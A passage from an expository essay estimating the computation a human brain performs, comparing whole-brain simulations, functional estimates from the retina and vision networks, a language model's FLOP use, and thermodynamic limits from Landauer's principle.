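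Some entries don't follow from their own inputs. One lists 2 × 10¹² operations per second for at least 50 billion neurons, 20,000 shared synapses per neuron and 40 spikes per second, but those inputs multiply to more than 10¹⁶. Another entry, for Hodgkin–Huxley neurons with 10,000 compartments each, gives 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. That is the number of operations per millisecond, so the figure per second should be 1.2 × 10²¹, which matches the corrected electrophysiology estimate. The width of the range in the literature is therefore a poor measure of the real uncertainty, because it reflects arithmetic errors as well as differences in the level of biology simulated.

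### Two models from 2025

Zanichelli and colleagues revisited the question 17 years after the roadmap. They call hardware requirements "radically uncertain" and work out two cases as reference points.

The simpler case uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, which are single points with a firing threshold and a voltage that leaks away between inputs. It also models the rise and fall of the current that each arriving spike produces. In the more complex case, each neuron has five compartments that follow the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which is probably enough to capture some of the computation in dendrites. The synapses also weaken with use and recover within seconds.

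Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the computing power by counting the operations needed to update one neuron and one synapse, following a method by Skocik and Long, and multiplying by the number of neurons and synapses in each animal. They assume 16-bit arithmetic. A simulation of a roundworm or a fruit fly would fit on one modern graphics chip (GPU), and a mouse would need a fairly small cluster of GPUs. A human brain would need a very large cluster, though no larger than xAI's Colossus, whose 100,000 H100 chips have a theoretical peak of more than 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

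Synapses account for most of this computation. The program updates all of them every tenth of a millisecond, so with 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, even one operation per update requires 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. By comparison, 86 billion five-compartment neurons at 1,200 FLOPs per compartment per millisecond require about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. A mouse has roughly a thousandth as many synapses as a person, according to the roadmap, so simulating its brain would take about a thousandth of the computing power.

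Zanichelli and colleagues expect that an event-driven program, which updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, would cut the required computing power by several orders of magnitude. In the more complex case, the neurons would then need the most computing power, about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. That is only a few times the top of Carlsmith's range, so much of the apparent gap between Carlsmith's estimates and those of the brain simulators comes from updating idle synapses.

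The saving is not guaranteed. Sandberg and Bostrom expected event-driven programs to be about as fast as ordinary ones, because a neuron with 10,000 synapses whose inputs each fire once a second receives 10,000 spikes per second, and an ordinary program taking steps of a tenth of a millisecond updates the neuron just as often. But their comparison assumes that the ordinary program skips idle synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues compare event-driven programs with one that doesn't, and they also warn that tracking so many events could use up part of the gain.

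Neither of the two cases is an upper limit. Very detailed models might use hundreds of compartments per neuron, and both cases leave out glia, the slower chemical signals, and the long-term changes in synapses that store memories. An emulation without those synaptic changes could not form new memories, so it would fall short of a brain-like AI even if it accurately reproduced a moment of brain activity.

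### What happened when people ran simulations

In 2005, Izhikevich simulated 10¹¹ neurons, about as many as a human brain has, regenerating the brain's anatomy at every step. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days on 27 processors. IBM later simulated 65 billion neurons and 16 trillion synapses on a Blue Gene/Q supercomputer, 388 times slower than real time.

A team at Fudan University in Shanghai came much closer to human speed. *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. With neurons firing an average of 7 times per second, the model took 65 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) reports that the team used 14,012 GPUs.

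Lu and colleagues found that memory access and communication between chips slowed the simulation far more than computation did. With 47.8 trillion synapses and a firing rate of 7 spikes per second, about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ spikes reach synapses each second, which is within Carlsmith's range and should have been easy arithmetic for a machine of that size. When they more than quadrupled the firing rate, to 30 spikes per second, the computing time rose only from 65 to 118.8 seconds. On that trend, around 50 of the original 65 seconds had little to do with the number of spikes, so a brain firing at Carlsmith's lower rates would still run far slower than real time on this system.

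Matching real time would take about 900,000 GPUs if speed grew in exact proportion to their number, and probably more, because every added chip has to exchange spikes with the others. The model also has fewer than a third as many synapses as the best count for the neocortex alone. Its cortical neurons receive about 1,000 connections each, and its cerebellar neurons only 100.

Small networks can run much faster than real time. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) cites a specialized system, neuroAIx, that ran a standard model of a small cortical circuit at 20 times biological speed. Larger networks are harder to simulate. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) simulated patches from 32 vision-related areas of a macaque's cortex, with 4.1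 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses, on 32 V100 chips. The simulation ran about 15 times slower than real time. They project that the European supercomputer JUPITER could hold 20 billion neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses, about the scale of the human cortex, but the projection doesn't cover how fast such a network would run.

*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, September 2026) reports a run with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about twice as many synapses as in the Fudan model. The run used 18,432 of LineShine's nodes, the separate computers that make up the machine, and sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, about 1 percent of those nodes' peak. Spikes travel in messages that average 357 bytes, while the network needs packets of several thousand bytes to work at full speed. The paper does not say how much brain time the run covered, so its slowdown is unknown.

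### Adding detail inside the cell

Simulations with detailed neurons have only been practical for much smaller networks. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), a review, cites a model of the rat's somatosensory cortex, which handles touch. Simulating ten minutes of activity in this model takes about six days on 120 processors, which is more than 800 times slower than real time.

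One of the largest detailed simulations so far models the whole cortex of a mouse, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Fugaku supercomputer. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* (2025) explains that each neuron has a branching shape made of many compartments, each with its own flow of charged atoms. Simulating one second of activity takes about 32 seconds, according to a blog post, *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025). Feng and colleagues report that the simulation used 145,728 nodes and sustained an estimated 7.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

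These figures allow a rough check of the roadmap. Simulating one second of activity in the mouse's cortex takes 32 seconds at 7.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ operations. The human brain has 4,000 to 40,000 times as many synapses as this model. If the number of operations grows in proportion to synapses, simulating one second of human brain activity would take about 10²¹ to 10²² operations.

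An older simulation gives a similar estimate. The largest network of full Hodgkin–Huxley neurons simulated by 2006 had 22 million cells, each with six compartments, and 11 billion synapses. A Blue Gene computer with a nominal speed of 11.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s took 5,942 seconds to simulate one second of activity. The same scaling gives between 6 × 10²⁰ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for a human brain, which is probably an overestimate because computers rarely reach their nominal speed. The two simulations ran almost 20 years apart on very different machines, and both estimates are close to the roadmap's figure for the electrophysiology level. However, the newer simulation's 32-second figure is secondhand, and a human brain differs from a mouse cortex in more than size.

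| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Seconds of computing per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, human scale | 65 billion | 16 trillion | Blue Gene/Q | 388 |
| Fudan, human scale | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 |
| Macaque vision areas | 4.1 million | 24.2 billion | 32 V100 chips | 15 |
| Mouse cortex, detailed cells | Nearly 10 million | 26 billion | 145,728 Fugaku nodes | About 32 |
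| CerebroSim, human scale | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 LineShine nodes | Not given |

### Spikes without thoughts

These simulations show how much hardware it takes to move spikes around a network the size of a brain. None of them thinks, and moving the spikes would take about as much hardware if the network's activity were meaningless.

The main reason for doubt is that the simulations don't reproduce a real brain's wiring in detail. Brain scans show roughly how strongly small blocks of tissue, each three millimeters across in the Fudan model, connect to one another. The programs fill in the individual connections at random, and CerebroSim also sets the strength of each synapse at random. A person's knowledge and skills depend on particular connections with particular strengths, which nobody has measured for a human brain.

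Evidence that the models behave like brains is limited. Feng and colleagues show that spike patterns look steadier in a model of a normal brain than in a model of an epileptic one. Lu and colleagues fitted their model to brain-scan data and reported a correlation above 0.65 between simulated and real activity in a visual task. This links the model to human data, but a model can reproduce the rise and fall of activity in a region without being able to do what the region does.

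CerebroSim could not learn in its present form, either. To save memory, it can discard its synapses and regenerate them from the same random seed whenever a neuron fires, which works only if the synapses never change. Feng and colleagues left out learning because they considered the biological evidence too weak to say how synapses change across the whole brain. Golosio and colleagues note that the Fudan system does not store individual synapses either. A program that learns has to store each synapse it changes separately, so it needs even more memory.

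Learning would also take a long time to observe. Many of the changes that store memories take hours or days, and at the Fudan model's fastest speed, one day of brain activity would take 65 days to compute.

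## What do artificial systems that do part of the brain's work suggest?

Another way to estimate the brain's computation is to start with a machine that does the same job as part of the brain, such as recognizing objects in photographs. Dividing the machine's FLOP/s by that part's share of the brain gives an estimate for the whole. For example, if a program uses 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to do the work of a thousandth of the brain, the whole brain's work should take about 10¹³ FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls this the functional method.

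The method doesn't require a theory of what happens inside a neuron, so it avoids the question of how much biological detail matters. But it does require judgments about what the brain region does, whether the machine does it equally well, and how to measure the region's share of the brain. Any of these judgments can change the estimate by a factor of ten or more.

### Scaling up from the retina

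The best-known calculation of this kind starts with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, chose it because neuroscientists understand it unusually well and because roboticists had written programs that do similar work. About a million ganglion cells carry the retina's output to the rest of the brain. Each one signals differences in brightness, across space or over time, in its own small patch of the image. Moravec counts this as a million detections of edges or motion, repeated about ten times a second. Robot vision programs took about 100 computer instructions per detection:

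10⁶ detections × 100 instructions × 10 times per second = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain has a volume of about 1,500 cubic centimeters, which Moravec puts at 100,000 times the retina's. Scaling up by that factor gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. The difference between an instruction and a FLOP is small compared with the other uncertainties.

The factor of 100,000 is much less certain than it looks. Carlsmith cites measurements by Sarpeshkar that put the retina's volume at 0.4 cubic centimeters. The brain would then be only about 4,000 times as large, and the total would fall to 4 × 10¹². According to *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec had earlier scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10¹³. He came to prefer volume because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Anders Sandberg objected that the two tissues differ too much to compare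 by volume, and preferred to count neurons.

Moravec's total works out to 1,000 instructions per second per neuron, which he concedes is probably too few to simulate a real neuron. His estimate is for efficient programs that reproduce the combined output of groups of about a thousand neurons, so he assumes that nothing important depends on what each cell in a group does.

### Neural networks that imitate the retina

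Besides detecting edges and motion, the retina can anticipate where a moving object will be, signal when an expected flash doesn't occur, adjust to different light levels, and suppress vision during rapid eye movements. Carlsmith therefore looked at artificial neural networks that predict how ganglion cells respond to natural images.

In 2019, Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained a three-layer network on recordings from salamander retinal cells. Its predictions correlated with the cells' responses at more than 0.7, close to the limit of about 0.8 set by the cells' own variability. The network takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs to predict one second of activity. Most of that computation is in layers that many cells can share, so predicting 2,500 cells would take hardly more than predicting one. Carlsmith therefore divides the total by 2,500, which gives about 10⁷ FLOP/s per cell and 10¹³ FLOP/s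 for the retina. A 2017 network by Batty and colleagues, trained on recordings from primates, takes about 10⁸ FLOP/s. Carlsmith assumes that the whole network serves a single cell, which gives 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina.

These totals are 10,000 and 100,000 times Moravec's, and the difference carries over to the estimates for the whole brain. The table shows Carlsmith's results for each way of scaling up.

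| Scaled by | Brain compared with retina | Moravec | Maheswaranathan | Batty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10³ to 10⁵ | 4 × 10¹² to 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ |
| Neurons | 10³ to 10⁴ | 10¹² to 10¹³ | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ |
| Synapses | 10⁵ to 10⁶ | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ |
| Energy use | 4 × 10³ | 4 × 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith treats the higher figures as only weak evidence that the brain needs more than 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. One problem is that the computing power per cell depends on how many cells share a network. A typical experiment records 5 to 15 cells, and with that many the salamander network takes about 2 × 10⁹ FLOP/s per cell, 200 times the figure Carlsmith uses. Nobody has run such a network for a whole retina, so the right number of cells to assume is a guess.

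The networks may also be much larger than the task requires. Their designers wanted accurate predictions and had little reason to look for the smallest network that could make them. EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier, uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to process ten images a second, about half as much as the salamander network. Yet it takes in larger images, in color, and identifies the objects in them, which no retina can do.

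But the higher figures could also be too low. The networks handle only small black-and-white images and a narrow range of scenes, and the retina probably changes less with experience than the rest of the brain. If learning takes a lot of computation, an estimate scaled up from the retina will leave most of it out. Still, several retina specialists Carlsmith asked were fairly sympathetic to the approach, and one, Markus Meister, did not think the retina was especially simple compared with other circuits.

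### Recognizing pictures

The visual cortex, which processes what we see, is more like the rest of the brain. Networks trained to label photographs also resemble it in some ways. Their early layers contain units that respond to edges at particular angles, as many neurons do in V1, the area where visual signals first reach the cortex. In a 2019 study of monkeys, a model built on such a network accounted for about half of the variation in V1 activity that the images could explain.

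Carlsmith starts with EfficientNet-B2, whose top five guesses include the right label for about 95 percent of the photographs in a standard test with 1,000 categories, which is roughly human accuracy. People can recognize about ten images a second, and the network needs 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to match that pace. Carlsmith then has to guess how much of the visual cortex does comparable work, and how much larger the network would have to be to match human vision outside the test.

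| Estimate | Part of visual cortex doing the task | Share of the brain's neurons | Increase to reach human level | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 0.1% to 1% | 10 times | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
| Middle | 1% | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 times | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ |
| High | 1% of V1 only | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 times | 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

The increases reflect weaknesses in the networks of the time. People can probably recognize more than 10,000 kinds of object, including a particular mug or chair. When researchers tested image classifiers on photographs from a new collection in 2019, performance dropped by 40 to 45 percent. Carlsmith's factor of 100 is roughly the extra computation used by a larger network that performed better on that collection. He admits that he made up the factor of 1,000. The estimate also depends on the task chosen. EfficientDet-D7, which locates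 every object in a picture, uses 300 times as many FLOPs per image as EfficientNet-B2.

It is even harder to say how much of the visual cortex does the same job as the network. V1 also responds to an animal's own movements, and in mice its response to the same image depends on where the animal thinks it is in a maze. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. The question may not have an answer, so even "a very small fraction" may not be a safe one.

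For these reasons, Carlsmith gives the functional method less weight than counting spikes and synapses. He still treats the visual cortex as weak evidence that his range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is not much too low. To get an estimate well above 10¹⁷ from EfficientNet-B2, you would have to assume that matching just 1 percent of V1 takes about 1,000 times as much computation as the network uses, which seems like a lot.

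### Drexler's petaFLOP/s argument

The engineer Eric Drexler was more confident. In a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, he argued that a machine that runs at one petaFLOP/s, or 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, probably exceeds the basic functional capacity of the human brain. A machine of about that speed cost $150,000 in 2017.

Drexler compares the share of a machine's capacity that a program needs to do a task at human pace with the share of the brain's activity at a given moment that the same task would take. Recognizing ten images a second takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, which is a hundred-thousandth of the capacity of a 10¹⁵ FLOP/s machine. If the task would take a thousandth of the brain's activity, the machine has 100 times the brain's capacity. Drexler makes the same calculation for speech and translation.

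| Task | FLOP/s at human pace | Assumed share of brain activity | Machine's capacity compared with the brain's | Implied FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing images | 10¹⁰ | 0.1% | 100 times | 10¹³ |
| Transcribing speech | 10⁹ | 0.1% | 1,000 times | 10¹² |
| Translating a sentence each second | 10¹¹ | 1% | 100 times | 10¹³ |

The shares are guesses, and Drexler invites readers to substitute their own. To conclude that the brain has more capacity than the machine, you would have to believe that recognizing images takes less than a hundred-thousandth of the brain's activity, and that speech and translation take similarly tiny shares. Drexler finds it implausible that so many substantial tasks would each take so little.

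Drexler's estimate from image recognition is 100 to 1,000 times lower than Carlsmith's middle estimate, although both assume that the task uses about 1 percent of the visual cortex. Most of the difference arises because Carlsmith multiplies by 100 to allow for matching human vision fully, and Drexler does not. The rest arises because one of them measures the visual cortex by its size and the other by its number of neurons.

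Drexler's choice of tasks probably also lowers the estimate. He could only use tasks that AI had mastered by 2019, and AI tends to master tasks that need little computation first. The comparison therefore leaves out tasks such as planning a research project, which no machine could do at the time. Drexler also excludes the formation of long-term memories from the brain's activity because AI systems then learned separately from running, but this is a large omission when estimating the needs of an AI that learns while it runs.

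### How much computation does a language model use?

Language models now make a wider comparison possible, because one model can translate, write programs, solve mathematical problems and answer questions about pictures. They process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it reads or writes, a model performs about 2 FLOPs (one multiplication and one addition) for each weight it uses.

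The word "active" matters because many large models use only a small fraction of their weights at a time. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small network routes each token through a few specialized blocks and skips the rest. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion are active for any one token, according to Le Fil IA's *Kimi 3.1 Pro (104B actifs, 2,8T au total)* (2026). TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that Moonshot released the weights for anyone to download in early November 2026.

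An adult reads about 240 words of English a minute, or four a second. A token averages about three quarters of a word, so this is about 5.3 tokens per second:

2 FLOPs × 1.04 × 10¹¹ active weights × 5.3 tokens per second ≈ 1.1 × 10¹² FLOP/s

To read at a speaking pace of 150 words a minute, the model needs about 7 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, roughly a thousandth of the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that Carlsmith considers more likely than not to be enough for a human brain's work. Even if all 2.8 trillion weights were used for every token, it would need only about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

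The rule of 2 FLOPs per weight leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. Attention takes more computation as the text gets longer, and K3.1 Pro accepts texts of about a million tokens. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reports that Moonshot limited this growth by replacing some of the model's attention layers with ones that need less computation. The calculation also leaves out the time needed to fetch the weights from memory, though one fetch can serve many users.

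### Counting the hidden reasoning

Reading pace is a poor guide to how much computation a hard problem takes. Many current models write a long chain of reasoning, often hidden from the user, before they answer. If a model writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning before a 300-word reply (about 400 tokens), it does about 50 times as much computation as the reply alone would take. To finish in the two minutes a person would need to speak the reply, it would have to produce 170 tokens per second, which takes 3.5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

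People also think before they speak, so it is fairer to compare the computation for a whole task. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain would perform about 2.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs in an eight-hour working day. K3.1 Pro could process about 140 million tokens with that many FLOPs, ignoring the computation for attention. If it used 10 million tokens to do the day's work, it would average about 7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s over the eight hours. Hidden reasoning can close much of the gap with the brain-based figure, but closing all of it would take an enormous amount of reasoning.

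This comparison works only for tasks that the model can finish, and the range of those tasks has grown quickly. Terminal-Bench 4.0 tests whether a model can complete jobs by typing commands into a computer. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on it, according to 问舟. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4 percent.

The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, which still fell short of the professional on more than half of the projects. Anthropic does not publish the model's active size, so nobody outside the company can convert this result into FLOP/s.

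### Is human-level work cheap, or is something missing?

The low figure for language models could mean that human-level work takes far less computation than the brain-based estimates suggest. By the functional method, if K3.1 Pro at reading pace does a tenth of the brain's work, the whole brain's work would take roughly 10¹³ FLOP/s. The total would reach 10¹⁵ only if the model did about a thousandth of what a brain does. That is hard to believe of a system that can write software and discuss most academic subjects, although a person's brain also sees, hears and controls a body at the same time.

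The brain may instead use its computation for abilities that the models lack. Continual learning is the clearest candidate. A language model's weights normally stay fixed once training ends. The model can use the text in its context window and save notes for later, but a month of work does not change its weights the way it would change a person's synapses.

Continual learning might not take much more computation. Adjusting the active weights by gradient descent after every token would multiply the computation by about two or three, bringing K3.1 Pro to roughly 3 × 10¹² FLOP/s at reading pace, which leaves most of the gap unexplained. But people learn from far fewer examples than language models do, and nobody knows how much computation it takes to learn from so few. If a brain gets more out of each experience by going over it hundreds of times, learning could explain the whole gap.

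Byrnes thinks that an AI able to do science as well as von Neumann will need important new ideas. If so, the computing power used by language models is not direct evidence of how much such an AI would need. But he doesn't expect the brain to waste much of its capacity. He guesses that processing that doesn't help with science, such as the sense of smell, accounts for perhaps a factor of two.

### The 2023 argument about GPT-3

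In 2023 Byrnes debated an early version of this comparison with Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain's efficiency. They used GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, all active for every token.

Byrnes assumed that the brain's language areas make up about a tenth of the cortex. He guessed that running GPT-3 twice accomplishes a vaguely similar amount of useful thinking to what those areas do in 0.3 seconds, and takes about a tenth as many FLOPs. If these guesses are right, the brain does less useful thinking per FLOP than GPT-3.

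Cannell argued that the brain's language areas and language models perform mostly the same computation. He cited experiments in which the internal activity of models trained to predict words matched recordings from people's brains. In his view, the brain uses a much larger network than the models do, with only a small part active at a time, which takes more storage but less energy and fewer operations. He estimated that the language areas perform about 10²² operations over about 30 years (10⁹ seconds) of learning, while training GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³ operations and far more text than a person learns from.

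Byrnes replied that similar activity is weak evidence that the brain and an artificial network use the same method. He imagined that scientists who knew only one simple kind of neural network would find similar features in similar layers of the visual cortex. They might conclude that the cortex was a network of that kind, even if it used a different design that learns from far fewer examples. He also asked why, if the brain's huge network exists to save operations, the brain still seems to use more of them than GPT-3. He accepted that a larger network might help the brain learn from less data, but doubted that this was the main explanation.

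Language models have since moved toward the design that Cannell attributed to the brain. K3.1 Pro has 16 times as many weights as GPT-3 but uses about 40 percent fewer for each token, and it is far more capable. How much the larger network contributed is unclear, because better training accounts for some of the improvement. But the comparison shows that the computation needed for a given level of ability can fall a long way within six years, so an estimate based on today's models may be too high for a mature brain-like AI.

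## Could the true figure lie far above or below the central estimate?

Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is in the middle of a range that spans a factor of 10,000, and other estimates fall outside that range in both directions. Physics provides one check that doesn't depend on how neurons compute. Ordinary computation must turn a minimum amount of energy into heat, and the brain uses only about 20 watts, which limits how much computation of this kind it can do.

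### The ceiling set by heat

Erasing a bit means setting it to zero whether it held a zero or a one. Two possible states of the machine become one, so the machine's entropy, or disorder, falls. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy can't fall, so the machine has to pass at least as much entropy to its surroundings by giving off heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out in 1961 that the minimum heat for each erased bit is k × T × ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the absolute temperature of the surroundings, and ln 2 is about 0.69.

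Carlsmith uses a temperature of 310 kelvin, because the brain sheds its heat into the blood and skull, which stay at body temperature even on a cold day. The minimum is then about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit:

20 joules per second ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second

The real energy budget for signaling is somewhat smaller, since by loose estimates 40 percent of the brain's energy goes to other work, such as keeping cells alive. That makes little difference at this scale.

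The result limits the number of bit erasures, so converting it to a limit on FLOP/s requires an estimate of how many bits each FLOP erases. An ordinary FLOP takes in two numbers and produces one, so it erases at least as many bits as one number contains unless the computer saves one of the inputs. Digital circuits also erase bits on the way to the answer, about 512 for an efficient 8-bit multiplication.

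| What one operation erases | Bits | Most operations per second on 20 watts |
|---|---|---|
| A single bit | 1 | 7 × 10²¹ |
| One 8-bit number | 8 | 9 × 10²⁰ |
| One 32-bit number | 32 | 2 × 10²⁰ |
| All the steps of an 8-bit digital multiplication | 512 | 10¹⁹ |

These limits hold for a computer that does ordinary arithmetic at body temperature, but the brain may not work that way. To apply them to the brain, you have to assume that a basic useful step erases at least one bit on average, and that one FLOP is enough to reproduce such a step.

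Neither assumption is a law of physics. In principle, a computer can do any calculation in reversible steps, which erase nothing because they keep enough information to recover the inputs. Finding the two prime factors of a large number can take many FLOPs without erasing any bits, because each such number has only one pair of prime factors. Christiano told Carlsmith that if evolution had access to reversible mechanisms, brains might have relied on them from the start. Michael Frank, a specialist in reversible computing, also thought that nearly reversible processes might play some part in the brain.

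The physicists Jess Riedel and Jared Kaplan thought both assumptions were probably true. Riedel pointed out that the senses exist to throw information away. Trillions of photons reach the eye, and the brain has to extract from them an answer, such as whether to dodge a rock to the left or the right. Kaplan expected that a computing system rarely does much with a bit before erasing it.

The better argument, in Carlsmith's view and probably in fact, is that the brain's hardware wastes too much energy to benefit from reversible computing. Reversible computing saves energy only in a machine that wastes almost none, and Frank says that building one would take far more precise engineering than today's best chips. By contrast, Riedel notes in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020) that the nerves that carry a simple signal to kick a leg use far more energy than the minimum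 for the few bits involved.

The upper limit is probably sound, but loose. According to Open Philanthropy's notes of a conversation with Kaplan, using it to estimate the brain's computation is a bit like using the world's population to bound the number of fraudulent votes in a US presidential election. Kaplan still found it a useful answer to people who think that matching the brain requires a very detailed biophysical simulation. The metabolome level in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, for example, takes 10²⁵ FLOP/s, over a thousand times the highest limit in the table. A simulation at that level might be the only way to copy a brain that nobody understands, but most of its arithmetic would go into reproducing chemistry. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) records that Wolpert, another physicist, considers the limit a strong objection to any claim that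 the brain's computation takes much more than 10²² FLOP/s.

### Is the brain close to the limit?

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the forecasting site Metaculus, would find it "pretty surprising" if biology had not come within a couple of orders of magnitude of Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. That would mean the brain performs at least 7 × 10¹⁹ bit erasures per second. At one FLOP per erasure, matching the brain would take far more than the 10¹⁷ FLOP/s at the top of Carlsmith's range, but at 512 erasures per FLOP it would take only about 10¹⁷.

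In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes replies that much of the brain's energy goes to moving signals. An axon uses energy in proportion to its length to carry a spike, and the signal arrives unchanged. Because no computation has taken place, this energy doesn't measure how much computing the brain does. Wolpert makes the same point about the complicated machinery a neuron uses to send one bit down an axon, and expects estimates based on Landauer's principle to be much too high.

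The brain probably uses far more energy than the theoretical minimum for its computation. A typical spike in the cortex releases 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ kT of energy, while Landauer's limit, the minimum for erasing one bit, is 0.69 kT. Even if we divide the spike's energy among 10,000 synapses, each gets enough to erase more than a million bits. If the brain were near the limit, each spike arriving at a synapse would have to involve about a million erasures. Carlsmith's high estimate for reproducing that event is 100 FLOPs, so it is hard to see what so many erasures would be for.

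In *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell argues on different grounds that the brain is efficient. Landauer's minimum, about 0.02 electronvolts per bit at room temperature, applies in Cannell's view only to a bit too unreliable to be useful, and a reliable bit takes about 1 electronvolt. (An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt.) Wires also lose about 1 electronvolt for every nanometer a bit travels. At an average of 10 bits per second, the brain's wiring would therefore need about 1 watt, or a tenth of that if it tolerates errors. Cannell also treats each synapse as an analog multiplier. To match the precision of 8-bit arithmetic, a synapse has to move around 100,000 charged particles at each use, which adds 0.1 to 1 watt for the whole brain. Since the brain uses 10 to 20 watts, Cannell concludes that it is within roughly a factor of ten of the best possible efficiency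 for a machine of its size.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, by a writer using the name DaemonicSigil, disputes each step of Cannell's argument. It argues that a machine can recover most of the energy that makes a bit reliable, and only Landauer's minimum has to become heat. Moving a bit requires no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any. Designers also don't have to use analog parts for multiplication. DaemonicSigil calculates that an 8-bit digital multiplication needs less than 0.32 electronvolts, while Cannell's analog version needs about 6,000.

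The digital figure is too low for any practical circuit, because it covers only the input bits. But at Cannell's own estimate of 1 electronvolt each, 512 erasures would use about 500 electronvolts, still less than a tenth of the analog figure before adding the wires. In the discussion that followed, Cannell accepted that the claim should refer to "conventional computation", meaning irreversible machines of the kind people now build.

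That is a much weaker claim, and neither version raises the estimate of the brain's computation. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell puts the brain at about 10¹⁴ synaptic operations per second, within Carlsmith's range for spikes through synapses. Cannell argues that this modest amount of computation has to use a lot of energy, whereas Aguirre infers a large amount of computation from the energy used.

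### Reasons to expect a lower figure

Carlsmith leans toward lower figures partly because the brain may use many neurons to represent a few numbers. Recordings show that about ten variables can often describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. Single neurons are unreliable, so the brain may have evolved to use large groups of them to represent one quantity accurately, which a digital chip doesn't need to do. Carlsmith would have investigated this possibility first if he had more time.

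Another reason is that the same method greatly overestimates the computing power of a chip. A V100 has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and ticks about 10⁹ times a second. Someone who didn't know how it worked might allow one FLOP per transistor per tick and conclude that matching it would take 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Similarly, when programmers simulated the 6502 microprocessor transistor by transistor, the simulation ran at a thousandth of the original chip's speed, even though the computer running it had about a thousand times the chip's clock rate.

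Evolution also worked under constraints that engineers can mostly ignore. It had to build the brain from slow parts, fit it inside a skull, grow it from a small genome, and modify old designs instead of starting again. Byrnes suspects that the cerebellum is largely a workaround for slow nerve signals, which chips don't have. A few people are born without a cerebellum, and some reports describe only mild effects on their intelligence. But the cerebellum uses less than 10 percent of the brain's energy, despite containing about 80 percent of its neurons, so Carlsmith doubts that leaving it out would save much computing power. Some tasks, such as surgery, probably need it too.

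### How Byrnes gets to 10¹⁴

Byrnes starts with Carlsmith's count of spikes through synapses and chooses a lower value at nearly every step. He prefers an estimate of 10¹⁴ synapses rather than 10¹⁵. He traces the larger number to an unexplained figure in a talk by the neuroscientist Henry Markram and to a calculation that gives every neuron as many synapses as a cortical pyramidal cell. He thinks the average synapse receives closer to 0.1 spikes per second than 1. These values give 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ spikes through synapses per second.

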